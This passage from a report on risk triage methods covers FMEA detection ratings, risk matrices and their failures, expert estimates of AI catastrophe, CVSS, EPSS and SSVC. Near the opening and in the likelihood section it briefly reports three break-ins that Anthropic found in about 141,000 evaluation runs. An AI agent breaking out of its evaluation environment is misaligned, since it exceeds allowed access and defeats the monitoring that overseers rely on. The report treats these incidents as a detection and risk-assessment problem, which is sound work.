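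An incident that has already happened has been detected, so its detection rating should reflect whether anyone would catch the next one, and how soon. How the incident was found is some evidence about that. Anthropic, for example, found its three break-ins by searching through past evaluation runs. A monitor that stops an agent within a minute suggests a low rating. If an outsider reports the incident first, or a search finds it months later, the rating should be high, and there may well be other cases that nobody has found yet.

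## Risk matrices: why rare disasters can rank low

A risk matrix is a table for rating risks by likelihood and consequence. Each row is a level of likelihood, each column is a level of consequence, and the cell where they meet gives the level of risk. Unlike FMEA, a risk matrix has no rating for detection. Most teams use matrices for planning, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* also suggests them for judging new safety concerns that incidents reveal.

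AI teams have taken up the method too. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, say that organisations rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact. A template for AI projects, *AI Project Risk Assessment Matrix* (2026), uses this table:

| Likelihood | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Medium | High | High | Critical | Critical |
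| Likely | Medium | Medium | High | High | Critical |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Under the template's rules, a High risk goes to the organisation's leadership, while a Medium one needs only defined controls and a monthly check. Leaders therefore may not hear about a rare, severe failure, even though they hear about an almost certain minor one. The table is also symmetrical, so a rare severe harm gets the same level as an almost certain negligible one.

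The designer of a matrix can choose each cell's risk level by judgment, or number the likelihood and consequence ratings and multiply them. VMIA's *Risk matrix*, a guide from the state government's insurer in Victoria, Australia, shows both methods. In its multiplied version, products of 1 to 4 are moderate, 6 to 8 are high and 9 or more are very high. Like the risk priority number, this method treats ordinal ratings as quantities.

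### A billion-dollar loss that ranks below a million-dollar one

In an invented example, event A has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and event B has a 0.9 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The matrix's likelihood levels are 1 (under 1 per cent), 2 (1 to 5 per cent) and 3 (5 to 20 per cent). On its consequence scale, level 4 covers losses of $1 million to $10 million and level 5 covers larger losses.

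| Event | Expected yearly loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% × $1 million = $100,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| B | 0.9% × $1 billion = $9 million | 1 × 5 = 5 |

B's expected loss is 90 times A's, but A's score is 2.4 times B's. The scores therefore understate B, relative to A, by a factor of 90 × 2.4 = 216. That factor has three parts:

| Part of the comparison | B relative to A, true | B relative to A, in the scores | Effect on B |
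|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, from $10 million to $1 billion | 100 times | no difference | understated 100-fold |
| Loss, from $1 million to $10 million | 10 times | 1.25 times | understated 8-fold |
| Likelihood | 0.09 times | 0.33 times | overstated 3.7-fold |
| All together | 90 times | 0.42 times | understated 216-fold |

The misranking comes mostly from the open-ended top band, which gives a $1 billion loss the same rating as an $11 million loss. If B cost only $10 million, its expected loss would be $90,000, and A would correctly rank slightly ahead.

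The likelihood bands help B overall, because A is 11 times as likely as B but its likelihood level is only three times as high. B does lose points by falling just below a boundary. A chance of 1 per cent would double its score to 10, but it would still rank behind A.

Closing the top band isn't enough to fix the ranking. If the designer adds levels in tenfold steps, $1 billion becomes a level 7, and B scores 1 × 7 = 7 against A's 12. Only adding the ratings instead of multiplying them isn't enough either, because A then scores 7 and B scores 6. Making both changes puts them in the right order, but B leads only 8 to 7 despite the 90-fold difference.

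An open-ended band on the likelihood scale can hide frequent small harms in the same way. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, so the weekly leak ranks higher because each spill is larger. But the smaller, more frequent spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

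### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox worked out how far a matrix can agree with a ranking by probability times loss. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, is the standard critique, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the proofs. With green for the lowest risk level and red for the highest, Cox asks for three things:

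- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in likelihood and consequence never takes a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour, at least where that colour is red or green.

No risk matrix can give all equal risks the same colour, because a line of equal risk curves across the grid while the cells have straight edges.

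Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The conditions then require every cell in the lowest likelihood row and the lowest consequence column to be green, and they rule out red in the next row and column. With three colours, a 3-by-3 matrix has only one valid colouring, with a single red cell in the corner where likelihood and consequence are highest. A 4-by-4 matrix also has only one, with four red cells in that corner. According to Krisper, a 5-by-5 matrix has two.

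This rule is awkward for anyone worried about rare disasters because it makes the cell for the rarest and worst events green. The lowest likelihood band reaches down to zero, so that cell includes events with almost no chance of happening. The AI template breaks the rule by rating rare, severe risks Medium. If its scales had equal steps, following the rule would lower those risks to Low.

The conditions also assume that there is a worst possible consequence. In the example above, A's cell covers expected losses from $50,000 to $2 million. B's cell covers expected losses from nearly zero upward, with no limit, so neither red nor green would be right for it. A designer who wants rare catastrophes to rank high has to change the scales, not just the colours.

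### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating, so the matrix gives no basis for choosing between them.

The results can be worse than a coin toss if likelihood and consequence are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse events are also the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's argument with a matrix that has just two levels on each scale. A risk is low if both ratings are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. Likelihood and severity always add up to the same number. Say that number is 0.75 and the boundary on each scale is 0.5:

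| Likelihood | Severity | Level in the matrix | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |

In this setup, every risk the matrix rates medium is actually smaller than every risk it rates low. Using the matrix to choose the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore always give the wrong answer, which is worse than choosing at random and being right half the time. This happens because one high rating is enough to make a risk medium, even though the product is largest when both ratings are moderate.

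Negative correlations between likelihood and severity are common, partly because people work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards. To test how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81, but the infections rated medium still had higher calculated risks than those rated low. The researchers got a reversal only after adding invented data points. The matrix did show range compression, as risks within the low band varied 1,000-fold.

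That result is somewhat reassuring, but the test was easy. The matrix used logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity by about ten, and such scales avoid some of the problems with risk matrices. The researchers also assigned the severity values themselves, from 10 to 100,000, and used them on both sides of the comparison, so the test could not have revealed a mistake in those values.

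### Thirty papers from the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that presented matrices as best practice. Every paper broke at least one of Cox's rules, and every matrix had an open-ended top band for consequences. In eight papers, a rare catastrophe could land in a yellow cell even if its expected loss exceeded that of anything in the red cells.

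Their main example is a drilling crew that loses fluid in a well, which could lead to three outcomes. The expected losses below use their midpoint for each band and their assumption of $50 million for a blowout:

| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | $1.25 million |
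| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | $2.5 million |

The blowout gets the lowest score even though it has the highest expected loss. $50 million is also a low figure for a blowout. BP's Macondo disaster in 2010 cost about $50 billion, a thousand times as much, and would get the same consequence score of 6.

Five of the 30 papers numbered their scales in reverse, with 1 as the worst level. Doing that here gives the blowout a product of 5, the fluid loss 6 and the well-control problem 8. The lowest product is now the most urgent, so the blowout moves from last to first, although the judgments about it are the same.

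The papers also defined the same words differently. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another. Thomas and colleagues also suspected that raters avoid the ends of a scale. In six papers with enough data, 83 per cent of likelihood ratings and 52 per cent of consequence ratings fell in the middle levels. The 52 per cent is weak evidence, since random ratings on a five-level scale would fall in the middle three levels 60 per cent of the time.

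They knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and they recommend against using them for any decision that matters. They concede that a matrix may be better than nothing, because it gets people to discuss the risks.

### Heavy tails and clean records

An open-ended top band is most misleading when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. Suppose that out of 1,000 incidents, 900 cost $1 million each, 90 cost $10 million each, nine cost $100 million each and one costs $1 billion. The ten worst incidents account for 51 per cent of the $3.7 billion total, and the single worst for 27 per cent. A matrix whose top band is "over $10 million" gives all ten the same consequence rating.

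With losses like these, a quiet period is only weak evidence that the danger is low. Event B has a 0.9 per cent chance of happening each year, so a firm has a 0.991²⁰, or about 83 per cent, chance of going 20 years without it. Its observed average loss over those years would then be zero. Even if B's chance were 10 per cent a year, the firm would have a 12 per cent chance of going 20 years without it.

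A rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of years, or other trials, without the event. Twenty years without an event can't rule out a yearly chance of 14 per cent. A firm would need about 300 such years to show from its record alone that the event belongs in the "under 1 per cent" band. Yet some matrices define likelihood by history. One of the oil papers called an event frequent if it had occurred in the organisation in the past 12 months. On such a scale, an event that has never happened tends to get the lowest rating by default.

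AI developers can collect trials much faster, because a trial can be a test run instead of a year. If 3,000 runs pass without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent per run. But that estimate applies to real use only if the tests resemble it. Even then, a rate just under 0.1 per cent would mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million runs.

The choice of unit can also move an incident from one end of the likelihood scale to the other. Anthropic had three break-ins in about 141,000 evaluation runs, a rate of roughly 0.002 per cent per run, which most people would call rare. At the same rate, a million runs would produce about 21 break-ins, so at least one would be almost certain. Triage forms that include the likelihood of a repeat should therefore specify whether it is per run or per year.

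### Defences and repairs

Julian Talbot (2018), an experienced risk practitioner, defends matrices, saying they keep a workshop on track and promote discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. In reply to Cox, Talbot argues that analysing a poorly defined matrix without its inputs doesn't show how people use one in practice. Like the similar defence of FMEA, this suits a workshop better than a triage queue, because somebody in a workshop will probably object if a blowout is ranked last. Vatanpour and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

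*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends using logarithmic scales in the matrix because they separate hazards of very different sizes. These scales reduce range compression but don't remove it. If each step on both scales is tenfold, the risks inside one cell can still differ by a factor of 100. The severity scale also needs either an upper limit on its top band or enough levels to reach the worst credible case.

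In 2015, the safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm suggested replacing the cells with continuous scales and plotting each risk as a point. This removes the boundaries between cells, so an event with a probability of 0.9 per cent no longer looks very different from one at 1.1 per cent. But a single point can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, review ways to show that uncertainty on the diagram.

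Baybutt (2015), in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, lists the lack of validation among the problems with matrices in process safety, and most of these repairs lack a way to check whether the ratings were good. An exception is *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), which derives warning levels from probabilistic forecasts and includes a way to score the warnings afterwards. That works where forecasters get regular feedback, as they do for weather. A triage team could score its ratings this way for common AI failures, but catastrophes are too rare to provide regular feedback.

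### Estimating probabilities and losses instead

Krisper would replace matrices entirely with simulation. Analysts estimate a range for each probability and each loss, and a computer simulates the outcome many times. The result is a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. The organisation compares this curve with the losses it is willing to tolerate.

The curve contains more information than the expected loss, which is only an average. A company worth $500 million would not survive event B, so it might reasonably give B even more weight than a 90-fold difference suggests.

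AI companies have mostly not stated their risk tolerance as a probability times a severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) graded five companies on this, and only xAI got any credit, receiving half marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers 12 developers and found little detail on how they estimate the probability of harm.

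NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* multiplies ratings for likelihood, severity and observability into a hazard score from 1 to 64. Each scale has four levels, so a failure with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood can score at most 16, while a failure with a severity of 2 can reach 32.

Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is also much harder than estimating that of a blowout, because AI catastrophes have no base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked 272 experts for estimates covering 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities within five years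 if organisations and governments took no additional measures.

The study shows why it helps to ask for probabilities as well as ratings. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition was lower, at 16.6 per cent. (The margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be real.)

But Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10 per cent. The highest level of their scale also has no upper limit, so it covers both 1 million deaths and the death of everyone alive, which is about 8,000 times as many.

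The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible. For some AI risks, it considers the error bars unacceptably large and recommends that analysts instead work through scenarios and state the level of risk clearly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that the field more broadly lacks stable scientific consensus because of the rapid pace of change.

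A very uncertain estimate can still be enough to rank a risk. Suppose an AI failure could cause a $100 billion loss, and informed people put its yearly chance between 0.01 and 5 per cent. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $5 billion a year. That is a 500-fold range, but even the low end is above the expected loss from event B and 100 times that from event A, so the failure ranks first across the whole range.

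This stops working without an agreed lower limit on the probability. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million gets an expected loss of $100,000, the same as A's. Anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can also push a far-fetched scenario to the top of the queue. No track record can settle either dispute, which is one argument for also having triggers that don't depend on likelihood.

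## The Common Vulnerability Scoring System: a formula tested against its users

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Security teams use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first. A US government advisory council commissioned the system in 2003. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has maintained it since 2005.

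CVSS rates security flaws, not the incidents in which attackers exploit them. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014, was in OpenSSL, software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. It let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys. Attackers used it to steal about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. It was reportedly also used to break into an American hospital chain and copy the records of 4.5 million patients. Both thefts have the same CVSS score because they involved the same flaw.

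### Eight ratings and a formula

Version 3.1, from 2019, calculates a base score from eight ratings, which FIRST calls metrics. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, they cover the qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users' environments. An analyst picks a level for each metric, and each level has a fixed number:

| Metric | What the analyst judges | Levels and their numbers |
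|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs preparation or extra knowledge | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
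| Scope (S) | Whether the attack can cross a security boundary into other components | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much secrecy, correctness or service the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If scope is unchanged, the formula is:

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

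The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability scores, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0. If scope is changed, two of the values for privileges go up, the impact formula gains a term raised to the 15th power, and that sum is multiplied by 1.08. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

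Like PointGuard AI's index, the score partly measures risk because it includes exploitability, though the exploitability metrics don't estimate whether anyone will attack. When scope is unchanged, these metrics contribute up to 3.9 points and the impact metrics up to 5.9.

The scores also produce many ties. There are 2,592 possible combinations of ratings, but some are far more common than others. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, counted 73,446 flaws with version 3.1 ratings in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) in January 2021. Of these, 9,979 had the same eight ratings and so the same score, 9.8. A team sorting the database by score would have needed another way to order them.

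### How Heartbleed came out as medium

An attacker could use Heartbleed over the internet, without preparation, an account or anyone's help. It exposed data but did not let the attacker change anything or shut the server down. Manion (2017), in *Desperately Seeking Severity*, gives its version 3 ratings as the worst level for all four exploitability metrics, unchanged scope, high for confidentiality, and none for integrity and availability. The calculation is:

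$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1 - 0.56) \times 1 \times 1] = 3.60$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 3.89$$

The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, a High. But version 3 came out in 2015, a year after the flaw did. Under version 2, Heartbleed had scored 5.0, a Medium. That version used different constants and rated confidentiality as partial (0.275), not complete (0.66):

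$$\text{Impact} = 10.41 \times 0.275 = 2.86$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 20 \times 1 \times 0.71 \times 0.704 = 10.00$$

$$\text{Score} = (0.6 \times 2.86 + 0.4 \times 10.00 - 1.5) \times 1.176 = 4.96$$

Almost all of the difference comes from the confidentiality rating, as running both formulas with both ratings shows:

| Confidentiality rating | Version 2 formula | Version 3 formula |
|---|---|---|
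| Middle level (partial or low) | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Top level (complete or high) | 7.8 | 7.5 |

In version 2, the top level of confidentiality impact meant that the attacker could read everything on the system. Heartbleed leaked only some of the contents of memory, so it got the middle level, even though the leaked data sometimes included an encryption key. Version 3 changed the definition so that the top level also covers a limited leak that does serious damage. Heartbleed would have been rated High under the old formula if the level had been based on how much the leaked data mattered instead of how much was leaked.

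The version 3 base score is still debatable because it gives confidentiality, integrity and availability the same numbers. A flaw that lets an attacker crash the server but steal nothing therefore also scores 7.5. In an interview for TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, Manion says that the operator of a safety-critical device would much rather lose data than have the device stop. A bank might well prefer the opposite. The optional environmental score lets an organisation adjust for this.

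Some rules use a single cutoff instead of the bands. Companies that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*. This escalation gate catches a flaw like Heartbleed, which scored 5.0, but it doesn't distinguish a 4.0 from a 10.

### The case against the formula

In December 2018 Jonathan Spring, Art Manion and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published *Towards Improving CVSS*. One of their two main complaints was that nobody had justified the formula by theory or experiment. The formula turns ordinal ratings into numbers, then multiplies and adds them, as the risk priority number does. The specification doesn't explain why "adjacent network" should be 0.62 or where the 15th power comes from. Manion, who belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, told TechTarget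 that even the group had not documented very well how it arrived at the maths.

The other complaint was that organisations treat the base score as a measure of risk. FIRST intends users to adjust it with a temporal score, which covers things that change, such as whether a patch exists, and an environmental score, which covers their own systems. Manion says people instead take the free base score and stop thinking. When analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center added these adjustments to their version 2 scores, the share of flaws rated High fell from 47 to 8 per cent. Heartbleed's score rose from 5.0 to 6.4, but its rating stayed Medium. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that someone has to keep updating the temporal score by hand.

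Defenders of CVSS blame the users for this second problem. Bruce (2019), a member of Intel's product security team, called it a "vulnerability management 101 problem" in a reply on a security mailing list, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. The blame is fair, since FIRST warns against using the score this way, but assigning it doesn't help much in practice if a large share of users do it anyway.

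### Twelve maintainers and 66 combinations

NIST, the US standards institute, gave a more careful answer to the complaint about the formula in a report by Mell and colleagues, including Spring. They explain that in 2014 and 2015, the maintainers sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity and hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each flaw in the right range of scores. No equation did so exactly, so the specification allows for an error of 0.5 points. On this account, the formula extends the maintainers' judgement from the flaws they sorted to all the others, and its constants don't need individual meanings.

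To test the formula, 12 maintainers compared 66 combinations of ratings that together covered 90 per cent of the flaws in the database. Using a program that showed two combinations at a time, each maintainer judged which was more severe and whether the difference was large. This took 3.5 hours on average. A voting procedure then merged the 12 rankings into one with 16 levels. The researchers looked for the set of scores that fitted this ranking while staying as close as possible to the real CVSS scores.

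The CVSS scores differed from such a set by 0.17 points on average and by at most 0.40. Compared with a slightly different set, the average difference was 0.13. All but one of the 66 combinations landed in the right severity band.

This is good evidence that the formula reproduces the maintainers' collective opinion, at least for common flaws. Nobody has formally tested the other 2,430 combinations that score above zero. Mell and colleagues concede that the critics are right about the mathematics in most cases, but argue that these mathematical faults do no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws. The same defence would not work for the risk priority number, because nobody fitted its products to an expert ranking.

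The study can't show that the maintainers' opinion is correct. If they all overestimated the danger of flaws that attackers can reach over a network, a formula with the same bias would still pass the study's test. Researchers would have to compare the scores with attacks or losses to check for that bias.

The collective opinion also hides a lot of individual disagreement. On average, two maintainers gave different answers on 22.5 per cent of the comparisons and put the two combinations in opposite orders on 14.4 per cent. One maintainer who repeated the whole exercise changed 27.9 per cent of their answers. Another had entered every rating backwards, which the researchers noticed only because the results clashed so badly with everyone else's. These experts were comparing ready-made ratings and didn't have to read a description of a flaw and decide on the ratings themselves.

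### Version 4: ranking instead of a formula

FIRST released version 4 in November 2023 and dropped the old formula. The designers sorted the new version's possible combinations of ratings, about 15 million counting the optional metrics, into 270 groups. Experts compared representative combinations from the groups, and their answers gave an order from least to most severe. The designers then chose where each severity band begins in that order and spread the groups in each band across that band's scores. Within a group, a small adjustment raises or lowers the score, so changing a single rating usually still changes it.

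The car industry did something similar when it replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table. The experts judge whole combinations, so nobody has to decide what "adjacent network" is worth on its own. The scores still look like measurements, but while a 9.4 outranks a 9.2, the gap between them depends partly on how many groups the designers had to fit between 9.0 and 10.

Heartbleed scores 8.7 under version 4. The flaw hasn't changed, but its score has risen over three versions from the middle of the Medium range to nearly Critical.

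Version 4 also drops the scope metric and instead rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. It gives new names to scores that include threat or environmental ratings, so that readers can tell when a published score is only the base score. The new names probably won't stop people from using the base score alone, since it is still the one they get without doing any rating themselves.

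### What 196 users did with the same flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested the step that the NIST study left out. They recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work, with 6.5 years of experience on average, and gave each of them written descriptions of four security problems to rate under version 3.1. There were eight problems in all, split between two groups of participants. The researchers looked at three metrics that experienced raters had told them cause arguments:

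| Flaw | Metric | How users split |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious image in a PDF opened in Chrome | Attack vector | Network 70%, local 30% |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | Local 60%, network 40% |
| Banking app that an eavesdropper can deceive | Attack vector | Network 60%, adjacent network nearly 30% |
| Malicious link that runs code on a web page | User interaction | Required 76% |
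| Malicious code stored on a web page | User interaction | Required 58% |
| Five of the flaws | Scope | Unchanged about 60%, changed about 40% |

Raters barely agreed on whether stored malicious code requires user interaction. Their agreement was 0.02, where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what random answers would give. The victim only has to visit the page, which some raters count as an interaction and others don't. The official examples say that it counts, but over 30 per cent of participants had never consulted the documentation. Years of experience made no difference to how often people gave the official answer, but consulting the documentation while rating did help.

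Scope was the worst of the three. One participant wrote that asking ten people for an opinion gets you "10 coin tosses". The choice can change the score substantially. One of the flaws let an administrator of some Cisco software read and change data without permission. Its official score is 7.2, with scope unchanged. About 40 per cent of users rated scope as changed, and that change alone would raise the score to 9.1 and move the flaw from High to Critical.

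Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, along with two new ones. For 68 per cent of these participants, the severity of at least one flaw changed. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed, 27 to a higher severity and 24 to a lower one. The changes therefore look like noise rather than a drift in one direction, unlike those in Detroit, where ratings fell as the physicists got used to their machine.

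These results probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary use. The researchers chose flaws and metrics that they expected to cause trouble, and participants worked alone from a short description. At work, 55 per cent of them have colleagues who always or often review their scores. But the flaws included the three types at the top of a widely used list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

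Version 4 fixes some of these problems. It removes the scope metric, which raters had to guess at, and adds a middle level for user interaction that covers visits to an infected page. Raters may also disagree about the new questions on harm to other systems, but finding out would take a similar study.

Wunder and colleagues report that 85 per cent of participants find CVSS inconsistent, and that 80 per cent still find it useful. The 85 per cent seems to be the share who agreed that scores depend on who calculates them. Only about half agreed that there is too much inconsistency. Many valued having a common language for talking to customers. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring", and people defend FMEA in much the same way. The survey also supports Spring's complaint about misuse, since 56 per cent used CVSS in assessing risk and only 55 per cent used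 the optional scores at work.

### Whether high scores predict attacks

Researchers can check the Common Vulnerability Scoring System against a large number of outcomes, which they can't do for most of the other schemes. Attackers exploit only a small share of published software flaws, and security companies record many of the attacks.

Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci used such records in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014). They compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that they had not, using the method that linked smoking to lung cancer. Fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. A published, working demonstration of the attack was a better guide, and a tool for it being sold by criminals was better still. Manion's slides cite their work for the conclusion that patching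 by base score is "a bad investment".

Later figures are a little kinder to CVSS. FIRST looked at about 139,000 flaws in October 2023, of which attackers exploited some 3,850 over the following 30 days, or 2.8 per cent. It compared two rules for choosing what to fix. One used CVSS, and the other used the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws it catches | Share of fixes that were for an exploited flaw |
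|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The CVSS rule does beat chance, because choosing 57 per cent of flaws at random would catch only 57 per cent of the exploited ones. But it is not much use to a team that has to choose what to fix, because it selects more than half of all flaws, and nobody attacked 24 out of 25 of those that month.

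This evidence counts against using the CVSS score alone to order a queue. In Wunder's study, 59 per cent of participants use CVSS for prioritisation, so they may be doing this to some extent. The evidence doesn't show that CVSS measures severity badly, because a score for how bad an attack would be needn't predict whether one happens, just as a score for potential harm needn't match realised harm.

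### EPSS: estimating the chance of an attack

EPSS, a machine-learning model that FIRST updates daily, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the model's inputs the vendor, the flaw's age, its CVSS ratings, online mentions of it and whether attack code is publicly available. Because EPSS produces a probability, a team can multiply it by an estimated loss.

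Koscinski and colleagues are less impressed with EPSS than FIRST is. They compared four scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months, and found very little agreement about which flaws should come first. They also looked at flaws that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, later added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Fewer than 20 per cent of these ever had an EPSS probability above 50 per cent before being listed, whereas CVSS tended to give the catalogued flaws high scores.

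The 50 per cent test seems too harsh. Suppose a model gives 100 flaws a 10 per cent chance each, and attackers exploit 10 of them. The forecast was accurate, yet none of those 10 was rated above 50 per cent. A good forecast of rare events will consist mostly of low numbers, so the test should be whether the exploited flaws had higher numbers than the rest. The comparison also favours CVSS because it gives high scores to a great many flaws that nobody exploits.

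However, the study does point to a weakness in EPSS, which has less evidence when a flaw is new. Many of the attacks in FIRST's test were probably on flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and it's easier to predict that attacks will continue than to predict the first one.

Its 30-day window can also mislead, since a steady 2 per cent chance each month adds up to about 21 per cent over a year. EPSS also ignores consequences. A flaw in the controls of a water plant may interest very few attackers and so get a tiny probability, even if one successful attack would be a disaster. A team that sorted only by EPSS would mistakenly rank such rare catastrophes low, as some risk matrices do.

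EPSS can learn from thousands of exploited flaws a month. A similar forecast for AI incidents would need a record of which failures happened again, and how often.

### SSVC: a decision tree instead of a score

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed their own alternative to CVSS in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the numerical score with a decision tree that ends in one of four instructions, from "defer" to "immediate". Organisations that write patches and organisations that install them have separate trees because they make different decisions.

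CISA has its own version, with four questions:

1. Are attackers exploiting the flaw? (No evidence, a public demonstration exists, or yes.)
2. Could an attacker automate the attack?
3. Would the attacker get partial or total control of the software, or of its information?
4. How badly could it affect essential work and public well-being? (Low, medium or high.)

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same while watching more closely for changes. "Attend" means telling supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

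For a hospital in 2014, Heartbleed would have been labeled Act once attacks began, because attackers were using it and could automate the attack, and the hospital's work was essential. The label is the same whether the rater calls the leak partial or total, a choice that changed the CVSS rating from Medium to High. A small business that hardly used its website could reach a milder label for the same flaw, whereas the CVSS base score is the same for every organization.

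The CISA tree has only 36 combinations of answers (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), so its designers can decide what should happen for each one. It also has something like an escalation gate. If the harm to public well-being could be irreversible, the answer to the fourth question is "high", even if the system is unimportant to the organisation's own work.

Spring, Householder and colleagues argue in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2021) that decisions shouldn't depend on differences smaller than the error in a score. They calculate that if CVSS is accurate to within about half a point, a flaw with a score of 8.9 is about 60 per cent likely to be High and 40 per cent likely to be Critical. A decision tree avoids this particular problem, but a rater who is unsure whether to choose "partial" or "total" faces the same kind of uncertainty earlier in the process. Spring and colleagues call their trees hypotheses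 that need testing before anyone can consider them fit for use.

SSVC has only four outcomes, so it also leaves many ties, as the car industry's lookup table does. Koscinski and colleagues found that putting many flaws into a few categories made it hard to decide which to fix first.

### The position in 2026

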